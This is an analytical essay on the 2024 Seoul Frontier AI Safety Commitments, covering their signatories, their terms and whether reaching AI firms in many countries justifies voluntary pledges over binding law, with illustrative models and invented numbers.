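# Voluntary pledges as a way to reach AI firms in many countries without a treaty

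## The Seoul commitments and the firms that signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about how companies will handle severe risks from their most capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and named sixteen organisations that had agreed to them. Four more joined later.

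The twenty signatories are unusually international, with headquarters in the United States, China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada, and none of those six governments could have imposed the text on all of them. The US Congress can write rules for OpenAI, but it has far less power over what Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, trains in China. Chinese regulators have similarly limited power over OpenAI. Extraterritorial laws (national or regional laws that apply to firms based abroad, usually because they sell in that market) partly close this gap. The British government published the text and keeps the list, but no signatory has its headquarters in Britain, unless one counts Google DeepMind, Google's London laboratory.

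The firms made a pledge, a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law and reaches firms only through each state's own law. For a treaty to cover every firm on the Seoul list, six governments, including those of the United States and China, would have to agree on a text, and each would then have to apply it at home. A pledge needs neither step, but it gives nobody any new power to punish a firm that breaks it.

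The Seoul summit also produced other documents that are easy to confuse with this one. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a general statement of intent, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. A day later fourteen companies, including Google, IBM, Samsung and Naver, signed a looser Seoul AI Business Pledge. According to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*, they promised among other things to help socially vulnerable people through AI, without details on how.

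### What the firms promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, has a preamble, three "outcomes" and eight numbered commitments. In the preamble, the signatories promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In a safety framework, a firm sets out which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it would not accept and what it would do on reaching that level. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the original signatories had a little under nine months to publish.

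In the preamble, the firms also affirm that they will follow eight existing best practices. These include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), guarding unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. Few of these practices were new. Red-teaming and information sharing already appear in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), and the UK government's press release for the Seoul text, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), describes the American promises as something to build on.

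Most of the substance sits under Outcome 1, that firms effectively identify, assess and manage risks:

- **I.** Firms assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** They set thresholds at which a severe risk, without adequate mitigation, would be intolerable. They monitor how close a model is to crossing one, explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
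- **III.** They describe how they will find and apply mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or tightening security around its weights.
- **IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go on developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the line. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
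- **V.** They keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes a threshold from Anthropic that a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A firm with that threshold tests whether its model has this ability. If it does, the firm applies the safeguards it has listed, which might include blocking certain requests and securing the model's weights, and then estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, the firm continues. It has promised to stop if the risk is above the threshold and it has no further safeguards to try.

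Each firm writes its own threshold, picks the tests and judges the result. Outsiders may advise, but none has a veto. Officials who say the firms agreed to "the same commitments" are right about the procedure, but the firms did not agree on a shared threshold and are free to set different ones. In the documents that METR compares, OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, whereas Microsoft's "high" level covers meaningful help to a person with a STEM education.

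*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the Seoul text drew on frameworks that three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had adopted before the summit. A pledge can be judged by its reach, meaning which firms in which countries it covers, and its depth, meaning how much it changes what those firms would have done anyway. For these three, the promise to publish a framework had almost no depth when they made it. Any real change had to come from the other thirteen firms, or from the pledge making it harder for the three to abandon their frameworks.

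Outcome 2 covers accountability inside the company and contains one commitment (VI). Firms promise to adhere to commitments I to V by assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and by keeping their internal governance under review.

Outcome 3 covers transparency to outsiders. In commitment VII, firms promise to report publicly on how they are implementing the other commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In commitment VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. Because of the words "if at all", a firm that involves none of these groups can keep the promise by saying so.

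All eight commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose AI that can perform many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the leading models. Read literally, this definition sets a high standard that rises as the leading models improve. A firm a year behind the leaders could argue that the thresholds apply to none of its models, even though it signed and is still committed to publishing a framework. Counting signatories by country may therefore overstate how many models in those countries the pledge covers.

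### What governments get, and which ones

To settle which government a firm should talk to, the signatories defined its "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. That is the US government for OpenAI, the Chinese government for Zhipu.ai, and the UAE government for G42. For Mistral AI it is the French government, although much of the AI law that binds Mistral comes from the European Union.

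Three of the eight commitments mention home governments. When a firm assesses a model (I), it should consider the results of outside evaluations, which may come from its home government or from other bodies that government thinks suitable. When it sets thresholds (II), it should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government. When details are too sensitive to publish (VII), it should still share them privately with trusted actors, including its home government or a body appointed for the purpose.

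These passages all use "should", while the firms' main promises use "will" or "commit". The passages also include the qualifier "as appropriate", so it would be hard to accuse a firm of a breach if it decided its government's input was not appropriate.

More important for the argument about reach, each firm shares private information with its own government, and the signatories made no provision for passing it on. If a Chinese firm had a worrying test result, nothing in the text would require anyone to give the details to the British or American government, and the same is true in reverse. Officials in other countries have only what the firm publishes or chooses to tell them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests frontier models, but among the listed firms it could count as a home-government body only for Google, and even that is a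 stretch. It can otherwise take part as an independent evaluator if a firm invites it, or as a body that a firm's own government has approved.

Under another cross-border clause in Commitment II, thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements" to which a firm's home government is a party. In May 2024 there was little for a firm to align with. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in November 2023, had the widest support. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) reports that 28 countries, including the US, China, France and the UAE, acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They did not set a level of risk that a firm could measure itself against.

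Ministers at Seoul came a step closer by issuing a statement that they aimed to develop shared thresholds before the French summit. But *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, an account by the law firm Freshfields, notes that China was not among the 27 countries behind the statement. So the clause, if anything, required less of Zhipu.ai than of OpenAI, even though both had accepted the same words.

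Under a clause in the preamble, the firms may change their approaches to the three outcomes, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", because the science is still developing. They promise to be open about any change and to give their reasons in public updates, but they don't need consent from the other signatories or from any government. The clause doesn't distinguish between tightening a framework and loosening it.

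Firms routinely revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, eight of them from after the Seoul summit. Some revisions across the industry have changed core commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI firms on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds.

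Whether such firms broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the clause. The promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model is in commitment IV, so it may evolve, and a firm that has explained its reasons can say that it followed the rules. On a stricter reading, only the approach may change and the outcomes stay fixed, so a firm that no longer manages severe risks effectively is in breach even if it has explained its reasons. The stricter reading seems closer to what the governments advertised, but nobody has the authority to decide which one is correct.

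### The twenty signatories

The UK government has changed its official list once, adding organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as NVIDIA, the American chip designer; Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating research and code; and MiniMax and 01.AI, both Chinese developers of language models. The table gives the date on which the government listed each firm, which may be somewhat later than the date the firm agreed.

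| Headquarters | Listed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | 11 |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | | 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | | 1 |
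| **All** | **16** | **4** | **20** |

Cohere is the firm most likely to confuse anyone checking the count. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed it with Mistral among the European firms, but its headquarters are in Toronto.

Eleven of the twenty firms fall under the jurisdiction of the US government. The case that the pledges reach firms across many countries therefore rests on the other nine, especially the three Chinese firms, because Chinese companies would be the hardest to include in a Western law or Western-led agreement. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and by December 2025 METR had counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty firms. Some prominent developers, including DeepSeek, never joined.

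### Two tests for the reach argument

The UK and South Korean governments promoted the Seoul commitments by stressing how many parts of the world the firms came from. The UK government named four regions in the headline of its press release. In the release, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called it a world first for leading companies from so many parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments, and the South Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, said that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone. Defenders of pledges argue that a voluntary text is the way to get these firms under one set of rules, because no legislature governs them all and a treaty would be slow or impossible. Neither Sunak nor Lee said that his government had chosen a pledge over a law because the firms were spread across so many countries.

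The ability to reach AI firms in many countries without a treaty may be a good reason to rely on pledges. It may also be a rationalization, meaning a reason that did not drive the choice or does not support it when examined. A government might adopt pledges to please its own AI industry and still, by luck, have a sound argument for them. It might also sincerely believe an argument that is wrong. So the reach argument has to be tested both on whether it motivated the choice and on whether it justifies it.

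On its merits, the case for the pledge requires that it cover the firms that matter and have some effect on how they behave. Twenty signatures achieve little if all twenty firms would have behaved the same without the pledge. The alternatives must also do worse. If extraterritorial law already covers most of these firms, or if a treaty was achievable, the pledge's wide coverage is a much weaker reason to prefer it.

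The other test is whether governments acted as if they used pledges because they could not bind foreign firms. If so, one would expect them to legislate for firms at home, pursue the firms missing from the list, and treat the pledge as a step toward something firmer. Several people who welcomed the text in 2024 expected it to be such a step. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the same UK government release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the pledge. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation.

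Early signs from Britain were less clear. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. It had reason to ask, because Politico had reported the month before that three of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had not yet given AISI access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

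Governments have continued to collect pledges since then, including from firms within their own jurisdiction. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 2026), LaCasse described a new set of principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had signed in Britain. He also reported that a White House task force had set deadlines for commitments it had obtained from major AI labs that September. The consequences of missing a deadline were unknown.

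## The case that reaching foreign firms is a good reason to use pledges

The ministers who announced the Seoul commitments treated the signatories' geographic spread as a real benefit. In the UK government release, Sunak said that the firms' agreement set a precedent for global standards on AI safety. Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, counted "better representation across the globe" among the gains since the Bletchley summit six months earlier. Lee, who argued that no country or company could make AI safe alone, was confident that the commitments would become best practice across the world's AI industry.

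British officials made the same point when Computer Weekly asked them about mandatory commitments. They said that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves and that the commitments set a global precedent by including companies from the US, Europe, the UAE and China. They did not say that this reach made a law unnecessary.

Spelled out in full, the argument is roughly this. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm could fall on any country, so people in Britain have a stake in what a firm trains in Beijing. Parliament has little power over that firm and a treaty would take years, if it came at all, but the firm can make a promise now. Even a weak promise from a firm that no other instrument covers is better than none, and collecting it costs governments little more than a summit. Defenders of the pledge are comparing it with having nothing, which is often the right comparison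 for a foreign firm but a much more doubtful one for a domestic firm.

### A firm signed where its government did not

The best evidence for this argument comes from China. The Chinese government joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. At Seoul, governments agreed two statements, one by leaders and one by ministers, and China signed neither. But Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, signed the firms' pledge. The table shows the signatures on the two statements, which the Australian Government reproduces, and the number of firms from each country that signed the pledge in May 2024.

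| Home government | Signed leaders' declaration (21 May) | Signed ministers' statement (22 May) | Firms that signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| France | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | 2 |
| China | No | No | 1 |

China's absence from the leaders' declaration doesn't mean much, because only ten countries backed it (the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea), and the UAE was missing too. The ministers' statement is a better test. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) lists 27 countries that signed it, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, as well as the EU. Chinese representatives took part in that day's discussions in person, but China did not sign. The British government gave no reason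 and said only that it looked forward to further engagement.

At Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu promised more than any government did. It said it would stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risks below its threshold. The ministers aimed for shared thresholds and recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, but no government committed to stopping anything.

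Zhipu's signature may be limited evidence for using pledges to reach foreign firms. The company signed on 21 May, a day before the ministers finished, so the pledge did not rescue a failed negotiation. Zhipu was also a single firm, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke in the British release about responsibility and human values without mentioning thresholds or halting development. A Chinese AI company seems unlikely to sign a text sponsored by two foreign governments if its own government objected. More plausibly, Beijing tolerated a company signing a text that it would not sign itself.

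But this last point strengthens the case for the pledge. If a state lets its firms promise something it won't promise itself, a text for firms can secure commitments that a text for states can't. Some Chinese researchers also supported the pledge. Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, welcomed it as a step towards public transparency. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted firms to share their experience of assessing risks and make their thresholds compatible, so that mistakes made in one country were not repeated in others.

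### Why states choose informal agreements

Long before Seoul, political scientists asked why governments so often do without treaties. Charles Lipson argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that treaties are weaker than they look. If a company breaks a contract at home, the other side can sue for compensation. Most treaties have no comparable enforcement, so a state that suffers from a breach usually has to retaliate or withdraw. But a treaty has a solemn, public form that everyone understands, so a government that breaks one loses more of its reputation. Informal agreements, such as joint communiqués or exchanges of notes, also rely on reputation, but with less of it at stake.

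Informal agreements can hold for a long time on that basis. The United States never ratified SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, yet both superpowers kept certain weapons within its limits for years, even while President Reagan was building up American forces and accusing the Soviets of violations. Informal agreements can also collapse, as one did under the post-war monetary system. European central banks had a tacit understanding that they would not convert most of their dollars into gold. Germany and France gave it up when they decided the US had stopped restraining inflation, and the system fell apart.

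Lipson gave four basic reasons for choosing an informal agreement: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the terms easy to change, and to reach agreement quickly. The last three fit the Seoul commitments well. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the votes in the US Senate, whereas a firm could sign as soon as its executives agreed. The firms kept the right to change their approaches as the science developed, which Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, praised. The governments had a text with sixteen signatories less than seven months after the Bletchley summit. By comparison, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how treaties work, opened for signature in May 1969 and came into force in January 1980, though that was slow even for a treaty.

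The wish to avoid a visible pledge fits the firms less well, since the British government published their names in a press release, but it applies to the governments. When Zhipu signed, the Chinese state took on no obligation and set no precedent that its diplomats might have to explain away later.

However, informal agreements are easier to abandon than treaties. Governments that skip ratification also miss the public debate that shows how much support a promise has and builds a constituency for keeping it. No parliament voted on the Seoul commitments, so no legislator has a vote to defend if a firm drops out.

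Whether a party keeps a promise that no court will enforce depends, in Lipson's account, on the immediate gain from breaking it, on the future benefits it would lose (and how heavily it discounts them), and on how much the particular violation would hurt its reputation. One can put a simplified version in symbols. A firm keeps its promise if

G < p × R × δ / (1 − δ)

where G is the gain from breaking the promise, R is what a trustworthy name is worth to the firm each year, p is the chance that others notice the breach and hold it against the firm, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, the last factor is 9. If δ is 0.5, it is only 1. So a firm that believes the next year or two will decide who wins in AI needs a much smaller temptation to break its word than a firm planning for decades. The Seoul text does little to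 raise p, because each firm picks its own tests and may revise its own framework.

By the same reasoning, newcomers have a motive to sign. Lipson noted that parties with a poor reputation or little track record may work to build a good name to create expectations about how they will behave later. In 2024 Zhipu was far less well known outside China than OpenAI or Google. For such a firm, if it hoped to sell abroad, R could be large, and signing was an easy way to start gaining it.

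But Lipson was mainly explaining agreements between states. States give up fairly little enforcement by choosing an informal agreement, because no court will reliably enforce a treaty either. For OpenAI in the United States or Naver in South Korea, the alternative to a pledge is a national law backed by courts and fines, so choosing a pledge gives up much more enforcement. His theory supports choosing a pledge over a treaty much better than choosing one over domestic law.

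### Soft law and the cost of signing

Scholars of international law call rules hard law if they are legally binding, precise and enforceable, and call anything weaker soft law. The difference is one of degree, and in another article in Simmons and Steinberg's volume, Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues break it into three properties. Obligation means that the parties are legally bound, precision means that the rules clearly define the conduct they require, and delegation means that third parties have the authority to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement can have a lot of one property and little of another.

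The Seoul commitments are not legally binding, delegate no authority to a third party, and vary in precision. An outsider could check whether firms kept the promise to publish a safety framework by counting the published documents, but would have little way to check the promises that apply only "as appropriate".

Soft law has advantages that might make it a sensible choice. It is easier to negotiate, because a party that can leave or revise a text later has less reason to fight over every word. It also works better under uncertainty. Suppose that in May 2024 governments had asked a firm to accept a legal limit on how much its models could help someone make a pathogen, with large fines for crossing it. The firm would not have known how soon its models would approach the limit, how reliable the tests would be or whether its rivals would be covered. It would have had good reason to refuse, or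 to bargain until the limit no longer constrained it. Under a pledge, it could sign first and find these things out afterwards. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto who studies AI regulation, praised the Seoul text partly for this flexibility.

Soft law also takes less from a state's sovereignty. It's hard to imagine Beijing accepting a right for British inspectors to test Zhipu's models, and the Seoul text contains no such right. Soft law also makes it easier for very different parties to compromise. The sixteen original signatories ranged from OpenAI to Samsung Electronics, which makes phones and memory chips. They could agree on one text partly because each would write its own thresholds, though the more the firms differ, the less a shared text can require of each.

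Only some of these advantages, those based on sovereignty and on the differences between countries, depend on the twenty firms being spread across six countries. The argument that the science is too young for law would be just as strong if all the firms had their headquarters in California, because nobody would know any more about where to set a threshold. It therefore doesn't support the claim that reaching foreign firms is a good reason to use pledges.

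*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) explains that a soft text can be enough for coordination, where each party will do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs, and all they need is a text to agree on. Suppose two AI firms can each hold back a dangerous model or race ahead. Each gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Whether a pledge helps depends on what a firm gets by racing alone. If that is 2, a firm that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, and a shared pledge can create that expectation. If it is 4, the firm will race whatever its rival does, and a pledge without penalties won't change that.

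Nobody knows which of these games the AI firms are playing, and it may differ from one model to the next. For small risks to customers, racing alone probably gains a firm little, because a firm that causes an accident suffers for it. For a model that would put its owner a year ahead of everyone else, 4 looks like the better guess, and the promise to stop matters most for that kind of model.

Their other explanation is about the losses that punishment causes. Harder rules bring heavier sanctions, which deter more violations. But when one state punishes another, for example with tariffs, the punisher usually suffers too, and the punished state's loss doesn't compensate the victim of the breach. States may therefore prefer soft law when they expect violations to happen anyway. This fits an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, where the two sides could easily disagree about whether a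 test result counted as a breach and then start a trade dispute over it. It fits a fine on a domestic firm much less well, because the money goes to the treasury and a court can settle what the test result meant.

### Steering firms without authority over them

Neither Britain nor South Korea could give orders to most of the sixteen firms, yet together they got all of them to accept one text. Political scientists call this way of governing orchestration. A government or international body that lacks the power to command, or doesn't want to use it, enlists willing intermediaries, such as industry bodies, campaign groups or standard-setters. It gives them support, publicity or endorsement, and they influence the people whose behaviour it wants to change. The intermediaries cooperate because they share some of its goals.

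At Seoul the governments could offer firms a summit attended by ministers and journalists, a place on a public list and, in Britain's case, an institute that could test models. The list itself had value, since the UK government's release described the sixteen firms on it as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which put Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, alongside Google. In return, each firm promised to publish a framework by a date when its peers would be meeting again. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of Inflection AI, said his company looked forward to discussing its framework alongside the others in France. Steering firms through pledges should work this way, with each firm preparing for an audience of other firms.

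The governments dealt with the firms directly at Seoul, and the intermediaries came in afterwards. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, said he wanted to work with industry, governments and scientists to put the commitments into practice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, wanted international agreement on the "red lines" that development should not cross, and METR later compared the frameworks the firms published. Neither organisation needed legal power to do this work across borders.

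Orchestration depends on intermediaries that have some influence over the target, and this is the weak part of the case for Seoul. An association of mostly American developers can put pressure on its own members but has much less to offer a Chinese firm or withhold from it. Orchestration explains how Britain got Zhipu's signature, which took an invitation and some prestige. It is less clear what would keep Zhipu to its promise after the summit.

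### Instead of law, or beside it

People who cite reach in favour of pledges may be making a strong claim or a modest one. The strong claim is that governments should use pledges instead of law because AI firms are spread across many countries. The modest claim is that governments should use pledges alongside law, or before it, because pledges cover firms that the law doesn't cover yet.

Most people who welcomed the Seoul text held something like the modest claim. Bengio expected other regulation to accompany the pledge and also valued it as a step towards an international system of governance. Hendrycks saw it as groundwork for domestic law, and Hadfield called it a step towards "tangible and effective regulation". Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, expected it to speed up the creation of shared standards and to inform policymakers. Christina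 Montgomery of IBM, one of the signatories, also spoke of combining effective regulation with corporate accountability.

The governments' own texts support the same conclusion. In their Seoul statement, ministers from the 27 countries recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions". The leaders' declaration endorses the firms' text less warmly than the press release did. The leaders "welcome" their own statement of intent on safety science but only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In diplomatic drafting, "note" is about the weakest way to mention something.

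It is harder to find anyone stating the strong claim, that pledges should take the place of law. None of the twenty-five people quoted in the British release did. The reply to Computer Weekly comes closest, and a government can also act on the claim without stating it, by citing the pledge's reach and then not legislating. The best argument for the claim is about competition. If the United States alone forced its firms to stop at a threshold, Chinese rivals could carry on, and the dangerous model would still arrive from elsewhere. On this view, a law that covers half the industry can be worse than a pledge that covers nearly all of it.

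Would that be enough? For the strong claim to succeed, all of the following would have to be true:

- The pledge changes how firms behave, and it does so even when racing ahead alone would pay.
- A law on domestic firms would drive development abroad or put those firms at a serious disadvantage, and governments couldn't prevent this by applying the law to everyone who sells in their market.
- Governments have to choose. If they legislated at home, they would lose the foreign signatures.

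Defenders seldom discuss the last condition, and it looks false. Nothing in the Seoul text made Zhipu's signature conditional on Congress leaving OpenAI unregulated. If anything, an American law would give Chinese firms more assurance that their rivals were bound. The competition argument also counts against pledges. A firm that kept its promise to stop would lose as much ground to a foreign rival as one stopped by law. Defenders can avoid this problem only by assuming that all the firms will keep their word or that none will have to.

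The modest claim requires less of a pledge, which has to cover some firms that no law covers, or cover them sooner, and change what they do at least slightly. It helps if the wording is clear enough for legislators to borrow, as some later did. The pledge must also not hinder legislation. Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard v. Soft Law* notes that most scholars had treated hard (binding) and soft (non-binding) law as alternatives or complements, and shows that they often work against each other. A firm lobbying against a bill can cite its pledge as proof that the bill is unnecessary, so a pledge meant to prepare the way for law can make it less likely.

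Another weakness of the version in which pledges come before law is that, without an end date, a government can keep saying "not yet" for as long as it likes. After enough years, that amounts to the strong claim. Bengio's version, in which pledges and law run side by side, avoids this problem and gives a government no excuse for waiting. A minister who accepted it could have kept Zhipu on the list and introduced a bill for domestic firms in the same week.

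## The case that the reach argument is a rationalization

No British minister did so. The government kept Zhipu on the list, and by December 2026 it had still not introduced a bill of its own on frontier AI. Critics of the reach argument can accept that a pledge can cover a Chinese firm that no British or American law covers. They argue that this coverage took little to obtain, and that governments relied on pledges even for firms they could have bound by law.

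### What wide agreement costs

In the early 1990s a group of international lawyers and political scientists noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes them when they don't. They concluded that enforcement matters little. They thought states usually fail to comply because the wording is unclear, they lack the means or circumstances have changed, so the remedy is consultation, help and openness. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little.

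They illustrate the mistake with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The two groups of orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals don't matter. But an orchestra chooses its own music, and one with little time to rehearse can play Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't learn much from counting wrong notes unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

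States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore mean that states keep whatever promises they make, or that they only make easy ones. To tell which, one has to know the agreement's depth. Nobody can observe depth directly, because it depends on what states would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: what states were doing when they signed, or what the trend before then would predict.

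The choice of baseline matters for the Seoul commitments, except for the three firms that already had safety frameworks. If a firm had no framework in May 2024, the pledge gets full credit under the first baseline for any framework that followed. It gets less credit under the second because frameworks were already spreading among the leading developers.

Downs and colleagues also explain why deep agreements need enforcement, with an example of two states that each charge 100 percent tariffs and consider equal cuts. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the deal, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. Each state values the next period's benefits at 95 percent of this period's. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the victim of cheating would suspend cooperation for two periods. Even if the victim would never cooperate again,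 the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent.

The same logic applies to AI firms, though they are not states setting tariffs, whenever they promise something they would gain by breaking. If a firm would face no penalty for breaking such a promise, it will keep only the parts that suited it anyway. The main penalty under the Seoul commitments is damage to a firm's reputation, which might get firms to do a little more than they otherwise would. Critics would therefore expect a text that sixteen firms from six countries could accept within months to require little, and the "as appropriate" clauses and self-chosen thresholds fit that expectation. On this reading, the wide membership that ministers advertised was partly a result of how little the firms had to give up.

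Defenders have a fair reply, drawn partly from the same article. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with a shallow agreement in itself, but they object to treating its good record as evidence that a demanding agreement would also work without enforcement. Defenders can add that each firm writes its own framework, so Zhipu's arrival did not weaken Anthropic's. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise also had a point about openness, since a party that expects others to discover its cheating has less to gain from it, even without sanctions.

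That last point only helps if outsiders can recognise a breach. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues found that the wording of the 2023 commitments was often too vague to show what would count as keeping a promise, and that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the firms. They recommend that firms report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment and whether they changed their conduct because of it, which would give outsiders evidence of depth.

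### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose ten firms carry equal risk. Each firm scores 0 if it behaves as it would have done anyway and 1 if it does everything a strict regulator could want. A law covers seven firms and raises each one's score by 0.6. A pledge covers all ten but raises each score by only 0.2. Assume that the pledge adds nothing where the law applies.

| Policy | Seven firms within the law | Three firms outside it | Total |
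|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Pledge alone | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Law, plus a pledge for the other three | 4.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The law has more than twice the total effect of the pledge, although it covers fewer firms. A pledge alone would overtake it only if it moved each firm by more than 0.42, which is 70 percent of the law's effect per firm. Reaching the three firms outside the law is worth 0.6 here, which is a good reason to collect their signatures but not to give up the law.

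The pledge alone would beat the law alone only if each of the three foreign firms carried at least about 4.7 times the risk of a domestic firm. A defender might argue that the foreign firms are more dangerous, which would make covering them matter more, but even then the law and pledge together would beat either one.

The better objection is that adding up the scores may be the wrong measure. If one careless firm could cause a catastrophe, the lowest score matters most. The law alone leaves three firms at 0, while the pledge raises the lowest score to 0.2, so the pledge does better on that measure. This is probably the best case for reach that can be made with such numbers. Still, adding the law to the pledge would not reduce the lowest score, and it would raise the total a good deal.

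The numbers change if firms use the pledge to lobby against the law. Suppose the law would certainly have passed without a pledge, giving 4.2. With a pledge, let the law pass with probability q. The expected total is then

4.8q + 2.0(1 − q) = 2.0 + 2.8q

which is greater than 4.2 only if q is above about 0.79. So a pledge that cut the law's chances from certain to three in four would do net harm. But if the law had only an even chance to begin with, the expected total without a pledge is 2.1, and the pledge is worth having unless it pushes the law's chances below about 4 percent. A pledge is therefore close to a free gain for a government that was never likely to legislate. It is much riskier for one that was about to.

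### Which government is making the argument

How convincing the reach argument sounds depends a lot on who makes it. The governments of the United States, South Korea and Britain all supported the Seoul commitments, but they had very different powers over the firms that signed.

| Government | Signatories based there | What it did about its own firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 of 20 | Collected pledges from 2023 and later rescinded an executive order with binding requirements |
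| South Korea | 2 of 20 | Passed an AI law after the summit |
| United Kingdom | None, though Google DeepMind is in London | Promised binding rules in 2024 and had no frontier AI law by December 2026 |

The reach argument is weakest for the United States, which could bind more than half of the signatories under its own law. The first seven companies to make the White House commitments, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven are American, so the need to reach foreign firms can't explain why the White House asked them for pledges.

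Defenders can answer that the pledges were meant to be temporary. According to Wang and colleagues, the firms said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Biden administration also issued an executive order that Wang and colleagues classify as mandatory, so in May 2024 the United States had binding requirements at home and a pledge for firms elsewhere. That was roughly what the modest version of the reach argument recommends. But the order was later rescinded, and the pledges stayed in place. A defender might say that Congress was unlikely to pass anything stronger, which may well be right, but that argument would hold even if there were no foreign AI firms to reach.

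South Korea is a better example for defenders of pledges, but it weakens the case for using pledges instead of law. Its legislature passed an AI law after the summit, and Naver and Samsung stayed on the list. This doesn't show what motivated Korean ministers, but they evidently didn't have to choose between pledges and law.

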